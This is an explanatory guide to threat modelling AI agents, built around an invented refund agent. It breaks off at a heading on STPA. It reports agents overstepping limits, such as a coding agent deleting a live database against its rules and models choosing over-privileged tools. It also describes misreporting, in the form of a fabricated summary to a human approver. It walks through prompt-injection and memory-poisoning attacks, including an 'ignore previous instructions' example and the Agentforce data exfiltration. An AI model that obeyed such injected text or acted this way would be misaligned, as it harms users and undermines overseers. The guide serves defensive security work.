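# Threat modelling AI agents before production: working with engineering and third-party risk teams, and living with imperfect controls

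## What threat modelling is and what AI agents change

Threat modelling means working out, before a computer system goes live, what could go wrong with it and what its owners will do about it. The written result, a threat model, records both, along with a description of the system and an explanation of how the work was checked. Microsoft employees did important early work on the practice from about 1999. Organisations now apply it to AI agents, which are software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human direction.

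Threat modelling uses a few basic terms, illustrated here with a payroll website. A threat is something that could cause harm, such as a stranger signing in as an employee and redirecting that person's salary. A vulnerability is a weakness that makes the threat possible, such as a login page that allows unlimited password guesses. A control is any measure that makes the threat less likely, such as also requiring a code from the employee's phone, or less harmful, such as waiting two days before new bank details take effect. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the controls in place. A thief who has both the password and the phone may still get in, and the employee may not notice within two days.

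### The four questions

Adam Shostack, a security consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, devised a widely useful outline of the work. It consists of four questions:

1. What are we working on? The team describes the system, or the part of it that is changing.
2. What can go wrong? It lists the threats.
3. What are we going to do about it? It chooses a response to each threat.
4. Did we do a good job? It checks the work.

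For the payroll site, a team's answers could fit on two lines:

- We are adding a page where staff change their bank details, and someone with a stolen password could change a colleague's.
- We will ask for a code from the employee's phone, and a tester will try to get past it before release.

In *Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2017) works through a web app in much the same way. He starts by asking how the app identifies each customer, and says he worries more about the answer for payroll than for a web comic.

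The wording of the four questions took from 2006 to 2014 to settle, and *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) gives reasons for most of it. "Working on" keeps the team's attention on the part it is changing now, where changes are still easy to make, whereas "building" would encourage the team to reopen the whole system. "We" replaced an earlier "you", which sounded like a consultant questioning a client. The second question avoids the word "threat" so that people without the jargon can answer it. Specialists have checklists for answering it, such as STRIDE, but nobody needs one to begin.

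In answer to the third question, a team can mitigate a risk with a control, eliminate it, accept it, or transfer it to someone else, such as an insurer. Eliminating a risk often means dropping a feature. Shostack's example is a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents, which the company never uses again but has to protect. The fourth question began as a mechanical check of things such as whether there was a diagram and whether anyone had filed the tickets, and grew to include whether the people involved found the exercise worth doing.

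In 2017 Shostack said that 80 to 90 per cent of the problems his client organisations found were reasonably straightforward. They could fix these with familiar measures such as permissions, encryption or multi-factor login. That figure reflects one consultant's experience and predates AI agents. There are good reasons to expect a lower share for agents, starting with how they work.

### The parts of an agent

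An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and predicts what text should follow. By itself, the model can only produce text. The software around it turns it into an agent.

A scheduling assistant, for example, has instructions from its developer to arrange meetings for staff but never move a board meeting. It has tools, which are functions or outside services it can call to read data or take an action, such as looking at a calendar or sending an invitation. Its memory holds notes from earlier sessions, such as that one manager takes no calls before ten. It also reads outside data, including emails people send it. Ordinary program code combines all of this into one long text, the prompt, and passes it to the model. If the model's reply contains a tool request, the code runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the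 task ends. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance written with five other government agencies, lists much the same parts and adds that some agents can create further agents to handle pieces of a job.

Instructions and data therefore share one channel, which is the first big difference from ordinary software. Anyone who can write something the agent will read can try to steer it. Prompt injection is text in an agent's input, such as an email or a web page, that the model follows as if it were an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate, without needing access to the recruiter's system, hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview.

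David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote the piece because experienced web developers tend to mistake prompt injection for something they already know how to fix. In SQL injection, an older attack, a visitor types database commands into a web form. Developers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the visitor's text to the database separately so that it is never run as a command. A language model receives all its text as a single run of tokens (fragments of text) and predicts the next one, so it has no such separation. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have as complete a remedy. Every source of text that an outsider can influence therefore belongs under "what can go wrong" in a threat model, including sources a web developer might overlook, such as the title of a calendar invitation or the text that a tool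 sends back.

A second difference is that an agent can act differently on the same input. Ordinary software mostly responds to the same input in the same way, so a passing test is good evidence of how it will behave later. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors attribute the variation in agents to chance in the model's output, differences in the surrounding text, and changes in the environment the agent reads from. A scheduling assistant that ignores a malicious email nine times may obey it on the tenth. Agents are even harder to predict when combined. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia, notes that agents in a chain behave differently than when they are evaluated on their own.

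A chatbot can be tricked into writing something harmful, but an agent can also be tricked into sending an email, deleting a file or paying an invoice, because it has permission to use the systems concerned. As a rule of thumb, David C suggests asking what the worst outcome would be if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. The NCSC, in advice from August 2026, treats every key and logged-in session available to an agent as part of its "blast radius", the reach of the damage if it fails (Turner, *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*). Operating system makers have started to respond. Shostack (2026), in *Appsec roundup*, links to an account of Apple changing the Mac's full-disk-access permission because of agents that run on users' own machines.

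### Who takes part, and when

Engineers have to take part because they know how the system really works and are the people who can change it. Shostack likes to invite every architect and let them argue about what they are working on, since everyone else learns the system from the argument. Security staff know how attackers operate and which controls tend to work. The business owner, the manager whose work the agent will do, can explain what the agent is for and what harm a failure would cause. They should also have a say in how much residual risk is tolerable.

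Software teams most easily forget to include the third-party risk team, the staff who assess suppliers before purchase and monitor them afterwards (many firms say "vendor risk"). Agents give this team more to do because, as Jenkins and colleagues point out, a single agent may combine a model from one firm, a framework from another and plugins from several more, and any of them may hold the logs that would explain a failure. Certification does not prove that a supplier is secure. *Cyber roundup* (2026), from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, describes a breach at Beacon, whose customer database software serves more than 1,000 charities and other organisations. Beacon's website listed two recognised security certifications, ISO/IEC 27001 and Cyber Essentials Plus. In August 2026 it told customers that an intruder with compromised credentials had probably copied the whole database.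 No AI agent was involved, but ICAEW wants buyers to ask what information a supplier has access to and what protects it, and those questions apply directly to agents.

In a May 2026 blog post that New Business reprinted, the NCSC asks organisations to decide, before they connect an agent to real systems or data, who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. In a small firm, one person may hold several of these roles. The NCSC adds that the people responsible need both the power and the incentive to step in.

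This work happens before release because changes are easiest then. Shostack compares threat modelling to measuring twice before cutting, and observes that a team that discovers a risk late has fewer choices and often ends up arguing about priorities. With agents, permissions and supplier arrangements become difficult to change soonest. Before launch, limiting the scheduling assistant to the calendars of the people who ask for meetings may take an afternoon. Six months later, staff and other programs may depend on the wider access, and removing it would disrupt them. In a hypothetical case from the six-agency guidance, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to reduce friction and checks its permissions only at launch, and other agents gradually come to rely on its output. Before signing a contract, a buyer can ask a supplier for logs or narrower access, or choose another supplier,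 but after signing it has to renegotiate.

Jenkins and colleagues also want threat models and an analysis of causes and effects before sign-off. But neither they nor Shostack, who sells training in threat modelling, measures how much early work saves. The case for it rests on reasoning and professional experience. The reasoning seems sound, at least for permissions and contracts.

### The six-agency guidance

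*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is the closest thing to a shared official position on the subject. Six agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published it on 1 May 2026: the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the UK, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA (2026) issued its press release a day earlier. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), this was the alliance's first cyber security guidance specifically on agentic AI.

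The document recommends practices such as keeping agents to low-risk tasks, and its disclaimer describes the material as general and not legal advice. Crowell & Moring nevertheless tell clients to anticipate growing compliance expectations and to keep records they could defend. This seems prudent, because after an incident a firm may well have to explain why it ignored recommendations from six governmental agencies. Newer advice has followed on particular points. The NCSC's August post is an interim measure that formal guidance will eventually supersede, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. In October three US agencies listed ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue agents, which Townsend (2026) covers in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

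The guidance sorts the risks of agents into five groups and illustrates each with a hypothetical scenario.

Privilege risks come from agents that hold more access than their task needs. The procurement agent is an example. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow gains the agent's access and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a legitimate agent took every action.

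Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets up the system. In the guidance's scenario, a customer support agent checks authorisation once, at start-up, and keeps using the old result. An attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component, uses the agent to reach account functions, and then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

Behaviour risks cover agents that do something harmful or unexpected, with or without an attacker. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they cause restarts. In another scenario, a malicious insider asks a software update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both.

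Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. A small coordination flaw can make several agents pass unclear tasks back and forth until they strain the system. If one agent then invents a result and the next accepts it as true, the failure spreads.

Accountability risks arise when a failure is hard to trace to its cause. For example, if several agents share the work of approving a payment that turns out to be wrong, it may be impossible to reconstruct which agent or design choice caused the error.

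These groups overlap considerably. The update agent is listed under behaviour, but it could delete the logs only because someone had given it broad write access, which is a privilege problem. The groups are more useful for prompting answers to the second of Shostack's questions than for classifying them, and a team that spends its meeting debating which group a threat belongs to has less time to find threats.

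The agencies firmly advise organisations to treat agent security as part of their existing cyber security work, not as a separate discipline. An AI system runs on software and hardware, uses networks and exchanges data with other services, so it faces many of the same threats as any IT system. Established principles still apply, such as granting the least access a task needs, layering defences, monitoring and planning for incidents. The NCSC also says in its May post that many of the risks are not new.

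Using existing processes for agents is practical because a company already has people who review access, vet suppliers and respond to breaches, and a separate AI process could easily bypass them. But according to the guidance, governance designed for human staff does not always transfer to agents, and tools and standards remain immature. David C makes a related complaint about web developers, who applied a familiar fix to a problem where it does not work. Existing teams and procedures are the right place to manage agents, provided that staff learn how agents differ from the software they know.

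## Mapping an agent's data, tools and permissions

In the first working step, a team answers "What are we working on?" by listing the agent's parts and everything it can reach, then drawing how data moves between them. The later steps depend on this map because people rarely look for threats to parts they do not know exist.

### The refund agent

In this invented example, an online shop builds a refund agent to handle its many complaints about late, lost and damaged parcels. The agent reads 10,000 customer emails a month. For each one, it looks up the order, checks where the parcel is, works out whether the shop owes a refund, and replies. It can issue refunds of up to $200 without approval, and larger ones go to a support supervisor.

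The shop runs only part of this itself. It rents the language model from an AI company, and another supplier runs the customer database, which holds 50,000 records. Delivery information comes from a parcel-tracking firm's MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. The shop's engineers wrote the refund tool, a short program that checks the amount before it instructs the payment company. If the refund is over $200, the tool also checks for the supervisor's approval first. The engineers also gave the agent a memory for notes on earlier cases, such as a customer whose parcels often end up with a neighbour.

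### Making the list

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to map the system as it operates, rather than the simplified version in the design documents. In practice, that means going through the configuration and stored keys with an engineer. The map should cover six things.

- **Inputs.** The refund agent's obvious input is email. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, also counts the text that tools send back and the descriptions that tell an agent what each tool does. Some database fields belong here too, because customers typed them.
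- **Tools.** The agent can read email, send email, look up a customer, track a parcel and issue a refund.
- **Credentials.** These are the keys and passwords that open the mailbox, the database, the payment company and the other services. The team notes where each one is and what it opens.
- **Memory stores.** The important detail is whose words can end up in them. A malicious email that finds its way into the notes could affect other customers' cases weeks later.
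- **Outside services.** The shop has four: the model, the database, parcel tracking and payments. Assessing the companies behind them is a separate job for the third-party risk team.
- **Human approvers.** The map names the supervisor and records how the software enforces the approval. The refund tool refuses to pay more than $200 without it. A line in the prompt telling the agent to ask first would enforce nothing.

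It also helps to list what the shop wants to protect, which security staff call its assets. These include money, customer records and customers' trust.

### Drawing the flows and boundaries

A data flow diagram shows the main parts of a system as shapes and the data moving between them as arrows. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends labelling each arrow with the type of data and the protocol that carries it, and leaving out details that don't affect security. The team then marks the trust boundaries, often with dashed red lines. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts that the organisation trusts to different degrees. Anything that crosses one may need to be checked or blocked.

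The refund agent has obvious boundaries where customers' emails come in and where requests go out to suppliers. The boundary between the agent and the refund tool is easier to miss because the shop set up both. But the model chooses its refund requests after reading strangers' emails, so the tool should not treat those requests as if they came from the shop's own code.

Microsoft also treats the code that assembles the prompt as a security boundary. For the refund agent, this code combines the developer's instructions, a customer's email, a database record and old notes into one text. Rewriting that text does not make it safer. *AI agents are exposing a security gap* (RK, 2026) describes a model that summarises an untrusted document and passes the summary to a second agent with write access to a live system. Whoever wrote the document can now influence that system, although nobody decided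 to let them. The arrow carrying the summary on the diagram should therefore keep the label "untrusted".

### What the credentials allow

For each tool and credential, the map should show the agent's effective permissions, meaning everything its credentials allow, which is often much more than the intended use requires. The refund agent needs to read one customer's record at a time, but the database supplier issues only one kind of key, which can read and change all 50,000 records. The refund tool checks the size of each refund but not how many the agent issues, so a hundred wrongful refunds could cost the shop $20,000.

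An accident in April 2026 shows why mapping only an agent's intended use is not enough. PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding agent Cursor for a routine task in its test (staging) environment. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live database. The agent had written rules against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

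Abdelwahab gives Railway's side of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine. Railway offers tokens that work for a single project, but this one covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't make it obvious which kind to pick. Mapping the agent's effective permissions, rather than just its intended use in staging, would have shown that it could delete anything in the account, but only if the map included a token that nobody had deliberately given to the agent.

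Excess permissions are common in ordinary computing. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1 per cent of their permissions, and a finding that 99.8 per cent of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a code-hosting site, had more permissions than they needed. Neither figure is about agents, but agents have an additional reason for excess permissions. Their needs change from task to task, so a fixed set of permissions that covers every task will usually be too broad for any one of them. The refund agent, for example, needs some way to reach every record because any of the shop's customers might write in, but each email concerns only one customer.

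A team also cannot assume that an agent will leave its spare permissions unused. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of them chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30 per cent of cases. The small open-weight model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9 per cent, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent. The choice of model matters, but the rates rose substantially after a tool had failed, which is roughly what happened at PocketOS.

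Permissions can grow after the team has mapped them. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes users who click "Always Allow" without checking what they are allowing, which gradually expands an agent's access beyond what anyone intended. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use MCP, adds that new server features bring requests for new permissions, which nobody withdraws when the features are removed.

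### Which actions can be undone

The map should also mark which actions the organisation can reverse. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and choosing safeguards to match. For example, staff can fix a wrong draft in a few minutes but cannot undo the leak of a customer record.

Whether an action can be undone can depend on the route an agent takes. At the time of the PocketOS accident, a person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The same deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately. Abdelwahab says that Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. The team should check whether actions can be undone through the route the agent will use, and ask how long recovery would take. Computing reports that Railway took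 two days to recover the data, during which PocketOS had to work from a three-month-old backup.

The refund agent's map can now fit in a table. The owner is the person at the shop who is accountable for the component, even if a supplier runs it.

| Component | Owner | Data | Effective permission | Trust level | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Support manager | 10,000 customer emails a month | Read every email; write to any address | Untrusted: anyone can send an email | Sent emails: no |
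| Rented language model | Engineering lead | Everything in the prompt | Request any of the agent's tools | Output no more trusted than the text behind it | Data sent to the AI company: no |
| Customer database (supplier) | Support manager | 50,000 customer records | Read and change every record | Mixed: customers typed some fields | Changes: yes, from backups. Leaks: no |
| Refund tool | Finance manager | Orders and amounts | Issue any number of refunds of up to $200 each | Trusted code that takes requests from the model | Rarely: the customer would have to pay the money back |
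| Parcel-tracking MCP server (outside firm) | Engineering lead | Tracking numbers and delivery status | Receive any text the agent sends; return any text | Untrusted | Data sent to the firm: no |
| Memory | Engineering lead | Notes on earlier cases | Read, add and delete notes | No more trusted than the emails behind the notes | Yes, if someone spots the bad note |
| Human approver | Support supervisor | Requests for refunds over $200 | Approve or refuse | Trusted, but relies on the agent's summary | Yes, until the payment goes out |

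### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a "nearly true" story from 1988 about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held both its usage statistics and the company's billing file. Users could choose where the compiler saved debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing data.

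The user could not have done this directly. In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission for the directory, and had no way to specify which one to use.

The procurement agent in the six-agency guidance is a confused deputy too. The attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow has no right to change contracts or approve payments, but gets the agent to do both by sending it carefully worded requests. The financial system accepts the agent's instructions because the agent is allowed to give them, and the system cannot detect that the agent is acting for someone else.

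A component's risk therefore depends on what it can reach through the agent as well as on its own permissions. *MCP-38* points out that an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined capabilities of all its tools. The parcel-tracking server only reports where parcels are, but its replies go into the same prompt as everything else, and the model that reads them can open customer records and issue refunds. To find such routes, the team can start at each untrusted row of the table and follow the arrows to the most damaging action they lead to.

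Hardy's solution was to have the user supply the permission together with the file, so that the compiler would not use its own permission by mistake. A language model cannot track authority as reliably, because it receives everyone's text in one stream. The ordinary code around the model can do some of this tracking, for example by letting the agent open only the record of the customer who wrote in.

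### Three properties to look for

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", offers a quick way to read the map. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he warns against combining three properties: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can hide instructions in the content, and the agent may then fetch the data and send it to the attacker. The third property is easy to overlook because any tool that can make a web request can send data out, even one that only loads an image.

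The refund agent has all three. It can read 50,000 customer records, it receives emails from strangers, and it can send data out in a reply or a request to the parcel-tracking server.

A 2025 attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product, worked in much this way. Researchers at Noma Security put instructions into a web form for sales enquiries, Willison reports. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, the instructions had it collect other potential customers' email addresses and add them to an image's URL. Displaying the image sent the email addresses to a server the researchers controlled. Salesforce had restricted where images could come from, but its list of approved sites included an expired domain, which the researchers had registered. Salesforce has since fixed the problem.

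Some agents have become much harder to attack. In a July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in its coding agent, Claude Code, with a safety feature called auto mode switched on. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could stop an attack through a malicious software package. The result is also specific to Claude Code with auto mode on, so the shop cannot assume its refund agent would do as well.

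An agent may have different tools in different jobs, so Schneider applies the test to each type of session separately. An agent that passes can still be unsafe, because the test covers only stolen data. Without the customer database, the refund agent might pass, but a dishonest customer could still get it to pay refunds it should not. Finding such threats requires the broader methods that come next in the process.

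### What the map misses

Even a careful map can be out of date by the time the agent runs. Almost all programs that connect agents to MCP servers enable new tools automatically when a server adds them, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025). If the parcel-tracking firm added a tool for redirecting parcels, the refund agent could send a customer's order to a thief without the shop changing anything. The six-agency guidance also warns that tools can load new software packages while running. The map should at least mark each component that someone else can change without asking.

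Agents that create other agents cause a similar problem. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors note that the people running a system cannot always see sub-agents and long chains of delegation. Although a team cannot draw sub-agents before they exist, it can record whether the agent can create them and which credentials they would inherit.

Other gaps are in the business process and will not show on a technical diagram. Salesforce's *Identify and Manage AI Agent Risks*, a training unit, gives the example of a quarterly compliance report that never reaches the regulator. An agent gathers the data and writes the report, a person signs it off, and the agent is supposed to email it. The agent reports that every step succeeded. Its permission to send email may have expired without anyone being alerted, or the reviewer may have approved the report without checking that it went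 out. Salesforce suggests writing out the whole workflow, from the event that starts it to the final update, and asking at each step what happens if the agent acts wrongly, too early or too late.

For the shop, this exercise would turn up a missing approval, even though every component in the table would be working as intended. A supervisor has to approve a $500 refund, but the same $500 needs no approval if it is split into two refunds of $200 and one of $100 on the same order.

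## Methods for finding threats to an agent

Once the map is finished, the team can take up Shostack's second question, "What can go wrong?" People tend to list problems they have seen before, and few have much experience with agents, so a method helps them look for other problems. Each method below has a different starting point: kinds of harm, parts of an agent, catalogues of known attacks, the route of a single attack, or the losses an organisation wants to avoid.

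### STRIDE

STRIDE is a list of six kinds of threat, named after their initials. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised it at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), an article from a security testing firm. The team takes its data flow diagram and considers, for each part and each trust boundary, which of the six could happen there. It ends up with a list of threats, each tied to a place on the diagram. A quick pass over the refund agent might produce these:

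- **Spoofing** (pretending to be someone else). A stranger forges a customer's email address and asks where that customer's order is going.
- **Tampering** (changing data without permission). Someone steals the agent's database key and changes delivery addresses.
- **Repudiation** (denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise). An engineer uses the refund tool to pay a friend and blames the agent, and the log does not record who made the request.
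- **Information disclosure.** The agent's reply to one customer contains another customer's address.
- **Denial of service** (making a system unusable). Someone floods the mailbox with junk. Genuine complaints wait, and the shop pays the AI company to process every message.
- **Elevation of privilege** (gaining powers one should not have). A customer writes an email that makes the agent issue a refund the shop does not owe.

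The last of these is prompt injection, so STRIDE has a category for it. But a team that had never heard of prompt injection would be unlikely to think of it from the words "elevation of privilege". The method relies on people who already know roughly how attackers might approach the system.

STRIDE remains useful for the ordinary software around the model. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) describes a source-code audit of OpenClaw, a program that runs AI agents on a user's own computer. The auditors applied STRIDE to each trust boundary, and four of its six categories (spoofing, tampering, information disclosure and elevation of privilege) led them to specific types of bug to look for.

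STRIDE also has weaknesses that predate agents. A 2015 study by Scandariato and colleagues found that STRIDE was relatively slow to apply and that analysts using it missed threats (cited in Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, 2026).

### MAESTRO

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome) in February 2025. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers and lists threats for each, about fifty in all.

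| Layer | What it covers | One of the listed threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model itself | A hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave |
| 2. Data operations | Databases and other stores the agent reads | Someone alters stored data |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Toolkits that developers use to build agents | Malicious code in a library |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and cloud services | An intruder moves from one server to others |
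| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | Sensitive data leaks through the logs |
| 6. Security and compliance | Security across all the other layers, including AI agents that do security work | An attacker evades a security agent |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The users, applications and other agents it deals with | One agent impersonates another |

The team sorts the parts of its system into the layers, picks out the listed threats that apply, and looks for threats that cross from one layer to another. It then rates the threats, plans responses, puts them in place and keeps watching for new threats. In Huang's example of a cross-layer attack, an intruder breaks into the infrastructure (layer 4) and puts malicious data into the agent's data store (layer 2), which corrupts the model at its next update (layer 1). The shop rents its model, so the last step would probably not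 apply to the refund agent, but an intruder on the shop's servers could still plant notes in the agent's memory.

Going through the layers can reveal parts that a team left off its diagram, such as logs. The refund agent's logs probably contain customers' names and addresses, and more staff may have access to them than to the database. The method can also reveal mistakes that involve no attacker. Bishop Fox applied it to an imaginary agent that books the cheapest flight, and noted that the agent might buy a ticket for the right day in the wrong year because the fare was lower.

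The layers are less clear-cut than they look in the table. Bishop Fox puts excessive permissions in layer 6 in one example and in layer 4 in another. Several of the listed threats, such as poisoned training data, mainly concern companies that train their own models. More seriously, none of the seven lists mentions prompt injection by name. Huang mentions it separately, as a risk for agents that hold open-ended conversations. A team that used only the lists would have to recognise prompt injection in entries such as "agent goal manipulation".

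### OWASP's lists

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes free guidance on software security, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, who helped to lead the project, introduced the entries in a blog post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives short definitions. In brief, they are:

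- **ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack.** Malicious content changes what the agent is trying to do.
- **ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation.** The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully, because of an ambiguous request, excess permissions or malicious input.
- **ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse.** The agent leaks, reuses or extends credentials it has inherited.
- **ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities.** Someone compromises a tool, prompt or other component that the agent depends on.
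- **ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution.** Ordinary language leads the agent to run harmful code.
- **ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning.** False or malicious information stays in the agent's memory and affects later work.
- **ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication.** Forged messages between agents misdirect them.
- **ASI08, Cascading Failures.** A false signal spreads through a series of automated steps and does more harm at each one.
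- **ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation.** A confident explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful.
- **ASI10, Rogue Agents.** An agent conceals what it is doing or acts against its owners' intentions.

A team goes through a list of known threats one at a time and looks for places on its map of the system where each could happen. The threats it finds have standard names, which makes them easier to discuss with suppliers and auditors.

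Applying ASI09 to the refund agent draws attention to the support supervisor. Suppose a customer writes that a $450 television arrived smashed, but attaches no photos. The agent writes in its summary for the supervisor that photos confirm the damage. The supervisor, who has forty other requests waiting, finds the summary convincing and approves the refund. The refund tool correctly enforced the approval requirement, but the approval gave no protection because the supervisor relied on a false summary. The customer may have planted the claim about photos in the email, or the model may have made it up.

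The list reflects the judgement of hundreds of contributors, informed by real incidents. In their post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues name an incident for six of the ten entries, but none for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09, so the list is not a ranking by measured frequency. The entries also overlap. They cite an attack on GitHub's MCP server as an example of ASI04, the supply chain entry. In what appears to be the same case, injected instructions made an agent read private files and publish them, which also fits ASI01.

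The longer taxonomy in OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) includes some threats that have no entry of their own in the top ten, such as exhausting an agent's resources, actions that nobody can trace, and human reviewers who receive more requests than they can check. The last would apply to the supervisor too. The taxonomy concentrates on threats specific to agents and leaves general software threats to other OWASP guides, so a team still needs a conventional security review.

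Anyone quoting the taxonomy's numbers should check which version they come from. MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy*, part of an online playbook, lists fifteen OWASP threats, T1 to T15, and adds its own, T16 to T47, with a warning that these are not OWASP's. Fidelis Security, a vendor, counts seventeen threats in OWASP's taxonomy.

### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, 2026). ATLAS lists tactics, which are an attacker's aims at different stages of an attack, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those aims. For example, stealing data is a tactic, and hiding instructions in a document that an agent will read is one technique for doing it.

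ATLAS is a reference work, so the team has to bring its own map and work out which techniques could succeed at each point. Some tools automate part of this work. ThreatFinderAI, one of the methods that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested, draws on ATLAS and an OWASP collection to build graphs of possible attacks.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors warn that ATLAS may leave out some attacks that only work on agents, because it focuses on the vulnerabilities of language models. They say the same of OWASP's older top ten for language model applications, which is a different list from the one above. A catalogue of attackers' techniques also helps little with accidents, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database, which involved no attacker.

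### Following one attack through several steps

An attack on an agent may pass through several parts that all look secure when a team examines them one by one. Schneider illustrates this with EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft Copilot that could leak data without the user clicking on anything. In an imagined STRIDE review of a similar assistant, access to the mailbox requires authentication, the software filters the documents it retrieves, only authorised staff can change the system's instructions, and the tools are on an approved list. Each part passes the review, but an attacker's email can still influence what the assistant retrieves, then what it plans, and then which tool it calls, until data leaves the company. Schneider argues that the team would find the attack with STRIDE if it applied the method to the whole route.

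In scenario-driven modelling, the team sorts its map of the system into five zones: inputs, planning, tools, memory, and communication between agents. It lists the ways an attacker could introduce content into each zone, then follows a specific attack from one zone to the next.

For the refund agent, the team might come up with this one:

1. A fraudster with a customer account emails the shop to say that the courier has admitted to false delivery scans on Elm Street.
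2. The agent saves a note that delivery scans on Elm Street are unreliable.
3. Over the next month, the fraudster has twenty orders of $200 delivered to Elm Street under different names, and reports each one missing. The tracking server says that all of them arrived, but the agent reads its note and disregards this.
4. The agent requests twenty refunds. The refund tool pays them because none is over $200.

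The shop loses $4,000 and the goods. Nobody stole a password, and the refund tool followed its rules every time.

Schneider turns the most serious scenarios into attack trees, with the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it branching out below. Some branches are alternatives, and others are conditions that all have to hold. The Elm Street fraud requires the agent to save the note, rely on it later and get the refunds paid, so the shop can stop it by preventing any one of these. Schneider then labels the steps with OWASP's entries (the note is a case of ASI06), chooses controls, and tries to defeat them on paper, for example by asking what happens if the fraudster never uses the same street twice. Finally, Schneider goes through MAESTRO's seven layers to find parts of the system that the scenarios did not cover.

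Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, built a multi-step attack on a test version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard that lets shopping agents make payments. A user wants one camera for no more than $50. First, a change to a checking agent's instructions lets it accept a higher limit if circumstances seem to justify it. Next, the merchant's catalogue includes a claim that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80. A pricing tool then returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming the payee. The checking agent raises no warning, the user approves, and the merchant charges $80. All the digital signatures are valid, and the attack fails if any one step is missing. A team that reviewed each part separately could easily have thought the first change harmless.

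The weakness of this approach is that each scenario covers only one route. A team finds the routes it can imagine but cannot tell how many it has missed.

### STPA and harm without an attacker

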